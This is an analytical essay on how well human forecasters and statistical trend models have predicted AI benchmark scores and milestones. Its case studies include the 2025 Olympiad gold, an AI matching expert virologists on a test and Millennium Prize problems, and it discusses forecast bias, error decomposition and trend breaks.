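The average combines errors in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. The scenario predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the leading AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. A forecaster could get an overall pace near 100% by being much too fast on some measures and much too slow on others, so the average is only a rough guide to accuracy.

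Todd notes that the scenario showed the timing its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. The two differ because a two-year project can run years late but can't finish years early. The authors should therefore have expected events to run behind the scenario more often than ahead of it, so a pace of 70% to 90% is weak evidence that they were too optimistic.

### Whether repeated misses in one direction show bias

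Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. When a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

A list of forecasts that AI has already beaten can make forecasters seem biased toward low guesses even when they aren't. The best score on a benchmark can go up but not down, so a forecast for December 2026 can turn out too low in April, but can't turn out too high until December. Even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated, about half of their medians would eventually turn out too low, and in October those would be the only misses anyone could list. This applies to the panel's 2026 forecasts of LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue, but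 not to forecasts for the end of 2025, where both kinds of miss could be observed.

The AI Digest survey is fairer in this respect, and it shows no clear bias. Five of its seven forecasts were too low, two of them by tiny amounts, but a fair coin gives at least five heads in seven tosses 23% of the time.

A longer run of low forecasts can have the same weakness as the four misses in the 2022 tournament, because the results are related. A simple model draws eleven random numbers, one for each of ten benchmarks and one for obstacles that slow all AI research. A benchmark beats its forecast if its number is higher than the one for obstacles. Each benchmark then has a 50% chance of beating its forecast, so every forecast is fair. All ten beat their forecasts if the number for obstacles is the lowest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the chance would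 be 1 in 1,024.

Adding more benchmarks from the same year doesn't help much. With twenty instead of ten, the chance only falls to 1 in 21. Misses in different years are much better evidence, if each year brings new surprises. The chance of ten low forecasts in each of four years would be about 1 in 15,000, so bad luck would no longer be a serious explanation.

Steinhardt's forecasters were far too low in 2022, but experts did fairly well in the next round. For the end of 2025, the AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, and the panel's experts were somewhat low on FrontierMath. The forecasts for 2026 look low so far, but only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before their target date. These results suggest that forecasters tend to expect too little from AI, but they don't establish that this is true of every group or every year.

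Todd describes two different kinds of mistake in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate of the past year or return to the older, slower one, so he often forecast something in between. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. He also failed to appreciate that, when a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This was forecaster error, because he could have checked the history of earlier benchmarks. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

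Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI is an exception among forecasting subjects because the best human and AI forecasters underestimate its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is an anomaly.

AI results have shared causes, which is a good reason to take those experts seriously. Surprises in world events are less related, so the same forecasting skill could produce a steady record on world events and several bad years in a row on AI.

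But luck doesn't explain why some people did much better than others on AI. The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks about as accurately as one could hope, and the forecasts in *AI 2027* were accurate to within a few months. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) argues that people with good records on AI got them largely by taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. They were worse at predicting politics and culture, which fits the AI Digest respondents' overestimate of public concern. So the anomaly may have less to do with the subject than with forecasters' habits, such as expecting slow change.

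The panel plans to repeat its questions, which allows another test that doesn't require any outcomes. Forecasters who expect to raise their forecast next year should raise it now, so a perfect reasoner's upward and downward revisions would balance out on average. People who keep revising in the same direction are reacting too slowly to the evidence.

In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. A single increase could be a response to nine months of surprising news, but that explanation will be much harder to believe if the same people raise their answers again in 2027 and 2028.

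## How well statistical models predict benchmark scores

Simple trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Statistical methods also remove most of the human judgment from a forecast, so their errors are easier to interpret. A researcher fits a curve to older scores, uses it to predict newer ones and measures the error. As with human forecasters, the unavoidable error is at most the measured error, unless the predictions were lucky.

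The limit applies only to the benchmarks and time span in the test. Some judgment also remains, because somebody has to choose the curve.

### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best AI models. Two predict the score directly from a single input, either the model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert that into a score.

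One measure of a model's ability is the first principal component of benchmark scores, a weighted average with the weights that best capture how models differ. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number accounts for about 80% of the variance in scores. The other measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site calculates the ratings from these choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

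The most accurate method started from the release date and used the weighted average:

1. Find the frontier models, the ones that no earlier model beats.
2. Fit a straight line to their ability over time, and extend it to the date of interest.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts ability into a benchmark score, using all the models.

The curve in the last step is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability + b))

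where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. If a × ability + b rises by one unit a year, starting from zero, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains shrink because few unsolved tasks remain, even though ability rises steadily. The curve is just as flat near zero, so the method avoids the mistake Todd made about low scores.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, in percentage points.

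| Intermediate step | From release date | From training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Weighted average of benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date may predict scores well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. It is much less informative about ordinary models than about frontier models. Release date accounted for more than 91% of the variance in frontier models' ability, which closely followed a straight line over time. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model versions on a public leaderboard and found that release date accounted for only about half of the variance in their main ability factor.

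The best error of 8.2 points probably understates the true error a little, because it is the lowest of six results and there were few frontier models to predict. The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be luck. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three harder benchmarks for January 2026. They used Chatbot Arena ratings, which were available for nearly all the leading models. One set of forecasts assumed that models would have only basic tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The other was based on the best published results, which usually involved more elaborate tools. The table compares both sets with the results at the end of 2025 and with the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey, which was conducted at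 about the same time as these forecasts.

| Benchmark | Basic tools | Best public tools | Survey median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are the best reported scores, so it is fairer to compare them with the forecasts for the best public tools. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Their root mean squared error was about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, but two benchmarks are too few to show that longer forecasts are less accurate.

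The curve's errors were similar to the survey respondents' errors on both benchmarks. The respondents' guess that companies would hide high Cybench scores probably explains only a small part of their error, because the curve didn't include that assumption and was still far too low. Either the public data in early 2025 didn't point to a score near 82%, or it did and neither the respondents' forecasts nor the curve reflected it.

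Human experts did much better than AI on RE-Bench, where the curve was fitted to scores from only eight models. Its 95% interval for when AI would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval nearly eight years wide is of little use for planning, but the data could not support a narrower one. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that the forecast might be too low, because nobody had worked hard to get good scores from those models.

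They also expected their forecasts to be too low in general. Their data came mostly from models that had improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI had recently introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This change may have made the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts too low, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

### Predicting one score from the others

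Even if forecasters knew exactly how capable next year's best model would be, they couldn't predict its score on every benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how much uncertainty about a score remains when other scores are known. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, so more than three quarters of the possible scores were missing.

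Two numbers per model captured most of the differences between models. The first is general capability. The second separates models that are relatively good at tasks such as coding and handling long texts from those that are relatively good at tasks such as competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points.

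They also ran a stricter test on 27 newly released models, fitting the method only on older models. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten of them almost guaranteed a tiny median error, and it was 0.5 points. Three models had more than 60 scores each, which makes this effect much smaller. Their median errors fell only from 4.7–7.0 points with five known scores to 4.2–5.7 with ten.

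The median error was about 5 points, so a forecaster who claims to be accurate "within 5 points" will be wrong about half the time. Some errors were much larger. Prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time, and 35 points wide to contain it 95% of the time. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same median, about 22 and 27 points would have been enough.

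Predicting a model's score is much harder without any of its other scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted scores from written descriptions alone and was off by about 15 points on average. Its error was about the same for results from 2025, after its training data ended, as for earlier ones. The 15 points is an average and the 4.6 points is a median, so they aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference is probably due to missing information that a few tests on the new model would provide.

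### What the remaining error consists of

When errors have unrelated causes, their squares add up to the square of the total error, so each cause's contribution can be estimated as a share of that total. The best backtest error is 8.2 points, which is about 67 when squared.

Pimpale and colleagues also tested the S-shaped curve on its own, giving it each model's measured ability instead of a forecast. The error was still 6.8 points, or 46 after squaring. So about two thirds of the squared error may have come from converting ability into a score, and only a third from forecasting ability. (The split is rough, because the 6.8 covers all models and the 8.2 only the frontier.)

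Part of the conversion error is luck, which has a larger effect when a benchmark has fewer tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. Its score will typically vary by 1.8 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks and by 6.3 points on one with 40. The square of 6.3 is about 40, which would be more than half of the 67. A short benchmark can therefore be hard to forecast even if ability improves at a steady rate.

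Wrong answer keys, by contrast, keep even a perfect model from reaching 100%, because some correct answers count as wrong, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100% on SWE-bench Verified. If 7% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, a model that solved 87% of the others would have scored 81%, almost exactly the actual result. The 7% is hypothetical, but it shows that a small number of faulty tasks could explain the whole forecast error. Someone who checked the tasks could have corrected for them, so this would be an information gap.

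Score differences due to prompts and tools can be larger than either. With Pimpale and colleagues' basic tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which changing the testing software moved scores by more than 5 points and repeating the same test moved them by 1 to 3. Specifying the tools in a forecasting question removes much of this uncertainty, but predicting the best score under any setup requires predicting how hard people will work to improve the tools.

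Training involves chance, so a company that trained the same model twice would get somewhat different scores. Public tables normally contain only one training run of each model, which makes it impossible to separate this variation from the rest of the error. Of the sources of error here, it may be the closest to unavoidable, because even the company can't know the outcome before training.

### Sudden jumps and scores near zero

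In 2022 researchers were unsure whether curves like these could predict benchmark scores. Srivastava and colleagues had found that on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, ability seemed to appear suddenly. Others called such abilities "emergent". In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers. Pimpale and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that progress that looks abrupt on one measure can be smooth on another.

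Steady progress on each step of a problem can look like a sudden leap when only the final answer is graded. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 90% increases that to 35%, and raising it to 95% increases it to 60%.

The same effect helps explain why benchmark scores are harder to predict than *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss is an average over a great many predictions, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more data and larger models. A benchmark usually gives credit only when the whole answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, the score also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option, which can change even while the average loss falls smoothly.

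Averaging across tasks also makes benchmark scores easier to predict. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2024) found that the overall BIG-Bench score was predictable from training computation, but scores on individual tasks were not.

Later work has made individual benchmarks look more predictable, mostly once models have begun to solve them. It is still difficult to predict when a score will rise above zero. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and today's best model solves none of them. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would score zero 61% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would do so 13% of the time, so a score of zero barely distinguishes the two rates. If the model then improves by one unit a year on the S-shaped curve, it takes 5.3 years to reach 50% from 0.5%, and 3.9 years from 2%. Ho and colleagues have a related problem because few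 models score well on the newest benchmarks in their data, which makes the estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty very uncertain and probably too high.

If researchers give partial credit, as Schaeffer and colleagues' point suggests, they can see improvement before a model completes any task. Better measurement could therefore remove some of the uncertainty about a "sudden" jump.

### Two trends that fit the same data

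Statistical forecasts can also fail because the trend changes. METR's 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Ho and colleagues report that the doubling time may have fallen to four months.

That difference is hard to see at first. Both trends in the table start from the 19 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The measurements through 2025 and their confidence intervals come from the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The April 2026 value comes from Globaia, a third-party website. According to Globaia, METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

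| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 19 minutes | 19 minutes | 19 minutes (9 to 34) |
| December 2024 | 33 minutes | 52 minutes | 39 minutes (18 to 84) |
| November 2025 | 1.7 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20) |
| April 2026 | 2.7 hours | 14 hours | about 17 hours |
| June 2026 | 3.4 hours | 20 hours | not included |

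The horizon doubles every four months on the faster trend and every seven months on the slower one, so after t months the two differ by a factor of 2^(t/4 − t/7). Both trends were well within the confidence interval after six months, but after two years the faster one gives a horizon about six times as long. The horizon reaches an eight-hour working day in January 2026 on the faster trend and in March 2027 on the slower one.

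Better measurements would help tell the trends apart sooner. The upper end of the interval for November 2025 is 11 times the lower end, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the slower rate. The lower end is only just above the slower trend, even 17 months after the starting point. METR also revised its tests during this period, so the last measurement may not be fully comparable with the others.

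A forecaster who couldn't choose between the two trends in 2024 might have predicted something in between, such as their geometric mean. For June 2026 that is about 8 hours, which is wrong by a factor of 2.4 whichever trend turns out to be right. Giving each trend a probability and reporting a wide range would have been more accurate.

### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best fit was two straight lines that meet in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before then and 15 a year afterwards. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its start. On METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a smaller speedup of 40%, starting in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

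The estimated date of April 2024 is surprising because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. One explanation is that the two lines have to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in late 2024, connected lines can fit it only by starting the faster growth too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports that explanation. It fitted eight curves to earlier data on four measures of progress, including the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and tested how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then growth two to three times as fast.

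The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly concern mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

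Several other accelerating curves, including some that imply very different futures, did nearly as well in the tests, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact growth rate. Someone extrapolating from 2026 therefore has the same problem as someone in 2024, because several trends fit the past but give different forecasts for the next two years.

### Whether the break was foreseeable

The time horizon data up to April 2024 showed no sign of acceleration. If the horizon had doubled every seven months since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it would have been about 19 minutes by then. The best model's horizon was 8.6 minutes. A forecaster with those figures would have had more reason to expect a slowdown than an acceleration, but nobody had them, because METR didn't publish the series until March 2025.

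When Ho and colleagues extrapolated their combined index in a straight line from September 2024, the forecast for the following year was also slightly too low. They deliberately chose the worst starting date, just as reasoning models appeared, and every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model. This error is therefore not typical of the method.

A break is easier to detect after it has begun. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doubling of the rate of progress usually became visible within two or three months, but the test raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Suppose a real doubling occurs in one period out of ten and the test always detects it. Only 23% of the alarms would then be real, so a forecaster who switched to the faster trend at every alarm would usually be wrong.

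Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should expect breaks in trends even if they can't predict when they will happen. He thinks extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but fails for tasks it can barely do or can't do at all. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could do, which left out programming, mathematics and image generation. For such tasks, he would start from how hard they are for any system, using evidence such as how much computation the human brain does.

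Erdil wrote after reasoning models had appeared, and the 2016 list is an example picked in hindsight. His approach gives a very rough date for human-level AI rather than a score on a particular benchmark. But the narrower point is convincing. A forecaster in mid-2024 could have known that new methods sometimes change the pace of AI research, and so could have allowed for both a speedup and a slowdown.

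So the date and size of the break probably could not have been predicted from public scores, but giving a narrow interval around the old trend was still an avoidable error. People at OpenAI who had seen early results from reasoning models presumably had better reason to expect a break. If so, part of the public's error came from not having that information.

### When the benchmark changes

A benchmark can also change between the forecast and the result, as OSWorld and FrontierMath did. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how much such changes affect forecasts with dates by auditing the public record up to August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions.

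METR had measured seven of these systems on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time horizon tests. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Time horizons that double every seven months on the old version would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new one. Over two years, the same systems would show nearly 18-fold growth instead of 11-fold.

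Joining old measurements to new ones would create a false acceleration of about 20%. This can't explain Epoch AI's 2026 finding, which is based only on version 1.1, but it could affect a forecast made on the old version and scored on the new one.

When a benchmark's successor contains different questions, the relationship between scores on the two depends on the scale used to compare them. Six systems had results on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a 10-point lead on MMLU went with a 13-point lead on MMLU-Pro. On the scale of the S-shaped curve, differences were about the same size on both tests. Costa sees no general reason to prefer one scale, but the choice changes any forecast that carries a trend over from MMLU to MMLU-Pro.

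Six or seven shared systems are too few to measure these links well, and a study that small would reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, according to Costa. Benchmark developers could provide this overlap by running a planned set of older models on each new version.

There is even less evidence on forecasts based on training computation. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. The closed systems often lacked a computation estimate, and none of the open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a time horizon. METR's tests also supplied 73% of the audit's quantitative results, so a flaw in those tests could affect many apparently separate results.

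Combined indexes still have this problem to some extent, because their makers revise them too. Epoch AI moved its Capabilities Index to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Scoring an earlier forecast of the index fairly requires either the old formula or a conversion between the old and new versions.

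## What was knowable before the largest misses

Curve fitting needs a series of earlier scores, which one-off events such as an Olympiad gold medal or the proof of a famous conjecture don't have. To judge forecasts of such events, we have to reconstruct what forecasters could have known at the time.

### How to reconstruct a forecast

To explain a missed forecast, we can list the relevant facts that were public by the date it was made, and those that only AI companies knew. Then we can look for people who wrote down a better forecast before the outcome. If someone did so from public facts, the miss was probably forecaster error. If only insiders did better, the likely cause is an information gap. If nobody did better, we can't tell whether the event was unpredictable or everyone made the same mistake.

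Hindsight bias can distort any judgment of what was knowable. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, because the clues that pointed to it now stand out. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a post written just after the 2025 Olympiad, is a good example. It starts from the 20-minute tasks that OpenAI's o3 could complete 80% of the time and assumes nine months of progress, with task length doubling every three months. That gives 160 minutes, well over the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem.

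However, the post shortens a four-month doubling time to three, on the grounds that mathematics is easier to check than other work. A four-month doubling time gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough, and the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured for the period since 2019 gives 49 minutes. All these choices were made after the result was known, and the discussion of the post includes a warning about this. The calculation also doesn't show what was knowable in 2022, when METR had not yet published any time horizons.

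Forecasts written down in advance avoid hindsight bias, but when many people predict unlikely events, a few will be right by chance. A correct forecast is therefore better evidence that the outcome was knowable if the forecaster gave reasons at the time and those reasons held up.

The cases below are here because the forecasts were badly wrong, so they can help explain large misses but not how common they are.

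### Olympiad gold in 2025

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% between June and October of that year. By then, several people had published forecasts of nearly the same event.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI system would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Early in 2022, Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

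Neither forecaster had studied the question for long. Christiano had never worked on automated theorem proving, and he thought there was practically no trend to extrapolate. But he raised his probability considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He learned that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and that some problems are easy for machines. AI would also have four yearly attempts, so a system could win gold with one lucky set of problems. He gave only a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

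Some readers who commented on the bet gave higher numbers. One, an Olympiad silver medalist who had recently served on the jury of a similar contest, thought existing algebra software could already handle most of the geometry problems, and gave AI a better than even chance of solving the easier combinatorics problems by 2024. After that, a program would need only one or two more problems of medium difficulty. Another put the chance of gold at 30%, based only on intuition. A third believed most people in deep learning would go above 16%, even without inside knowledge.

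A play-money market also covered a slightly different version of the question. One trader bet it down from 58% to 40% and thought even that was too high. Prices in a new play-money market are not very reliable, especially when a bet ties up money for years, so I would give the market much less weight than the readers' arguments.

By the end of June 2022, while the tournament was running, the best score on the MATH benchmark had jumped from 6.9% to 50.3%. Participants could revise their forecasts until October, and this public result was a good reason to raise a low forecast for gold. It did not imply any particular probability, because MATH problems need only a correct final answer, while Olympiad problems need a full proof and are usually much harder. The superforecasters' final probability was still only about a seventh of the one Yudkowsky had given before the jump.

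The wording could explain part of that difference. The challenge that inspired the bet required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky set that condition aside because it could prevent a capable system from winning. Superforecasters who worried about conditions like that would have given lower forecasts.

Even so, the superforecasters probably made an error of judgment, because other people using public facts had given gold at least three times as much probability and explained why. I am less willing to fault the tournament's experts, whose 8.6% was close to Christiano's figure. By the scoring Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed, gold favored Yudkowsky's forecast by only 2 to 1, which is very little evidence about who had reasoned better.

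The reasons were not entirely right either. The former medalist had described a specialized program combining solvers for different kinds of problem, but the winning systems of 2025 were general language models. The broader argument, that there were several ways to reach gold and a good chance of an easy year, was much more accurate.

Whether AI systems would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depended partly on which problems were set, which forecasters couldn't know in advance. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* reported that the best general-purpose models could solve two of six problems from a similar American contest. Google's specialized system had solved four of six at the 2024 Olympiad. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google's and OpenAI's systems both solved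 the same five problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. If one of those five had been much harder, both companies might have missed gold.

We can roughly estimate how much the superforecasters' error mattered by splitting their expected Brier score into irreducible uncertainty and forecaster error. If the right probability in 2022 was 16%, the irreducible part was 0.134 and the forecaster error was 0.019, or about an eighth of the total. If it was 40%, the two parts were 0.24 and 0.142, so the forecaster error was more than a third. In both cases, most of the expected score came from irreducible uncertainty. I am fairly confident that the superforecasters made an avoidable error, but I am not confident about its size.

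### Matching expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

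The participants could not have looked up o3's result, because it was not public when they answered. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers measured how the virologists and the models compared only after the forecasts had shown how important the threshold was. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, published under the same title, says that AI reached some of the capabilities "in the months after [the participants] were surveyed".

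The participants were forecasting something only months away, and most were off by more than five years. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, four months before the April result, so the model that passed the test was probably finished or nearly finished around the time they answered.

This is much like the die that has already landed under a cup. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a match by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the months from the start of 2025. That implies about a 3% chance of a match in the first four months, so an early result looks like very bad luck. But someone with access to o3, the test and a few teams of virologists could have found the answer by giving the test to both.

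Participants also didn't know how the virologists would score. A participant could have judged AI correctly and still given too late a date by overestimating the human teams.

An information gap therefore probably caused much of the error, and I am fairly sure that chance caused little of it. I am much less sure how much was forecaster error. Some participants must have expected a match before 2030, but even a forecast of 2028 would have been years out, so their answers are weak evidence that public facts pointed to 2025. Biologists may know less about recent AI models than people who follow the field, but the generalist forecasters made a similar mistake.

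The organizers could have closed much of the gap by testing the virologists and the latest models first. They could then have shown participants the scores or dropped the question because AI was about to pass.

Forecasters in this field also sometimes overestimate AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomized trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices with only the internet to succeed at three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 7% and 5%.

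### Famous unsolved problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. On September 8, OpenAI announced that AI had solved a second, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. AI agents showed that solutions to the equations can "blow up", and a computer verified the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On November 20 an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

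Hardly anyone expected this so soon, but the forecasts were not all about the same event. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, and Alexander cites the 5% chance that top forecasters gave in the summer of 2026. Metaculus also had an older public question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also answered a question about the Millennium problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the results. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains his own answers in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

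| Forecaster | Date | What had to happen | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median around 2054 |
| 14 Metaculus users | October 2024 or later | AI solves a Millennium problem independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median December 2033 |
| Experts on the panel | Summer 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem, and the Clay Institute accepts it | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
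| Mayland | 2025 | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | Probably summer 2025 | Probably the same | 7% by December 2027 |
| Top forecasters | Summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% |

Mayland said 2% because he noticed a rule that is easy to miss when answering the panel's question. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, within four months of the survey.

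The median expert said 10%. Under the rules, this was probably too high, because AI's September 2026 solution to a Millennium problem can't count before September 2028. The rules were public, so the error was avoidable. People talk about the opposite error, because the solution makes 10% look too low. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but it too may score quite well if it was his answer to the panel's question, as the date and his membership of the panel suggest.

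The 2030 question remains open. In the only previous case, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. A similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes decision in 2033. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't seek the prize. We can't convert the experts' 20% by 2030 into a forecast of when AI would find a proof, because we don't know how many experts took the two-year wait into account.

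#### The researchers in December 2024

The researchers' median was about 28 years too late, which sounds worse than it is. Someone who gives AI the same chance of success every year, and an even chance of succeeding by 2054, gives it about a 4% chance of succeeding by September 2026, so the outcome was surprising on that view but not impossible.

The Metaculus users expected success about two decades sooner, even though their question was stricter. They seem to have relied on public information, so their forecast is some evidence of forecaster error by the researchers. But there were only 14 users, and after three more joined, their median shifted later by two years, to December 2035. I think, with low confidence, that forecaster error is the most likely explanation for much of the researchers' miss.

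Another Metaculus forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%. Suppose people solve one of the problems every 25 years on average, and AI solves one every 41 years. AI then has a 38% chance of solving the next one, but the median wait for an AI solution is still 28 years. A forecaster could therefore have said 38% and agreed with the researchers about 2054.

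#### The panel and Todd in summer 2025

A specific clue was public by the summer of 2025. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. According to LEAP, panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

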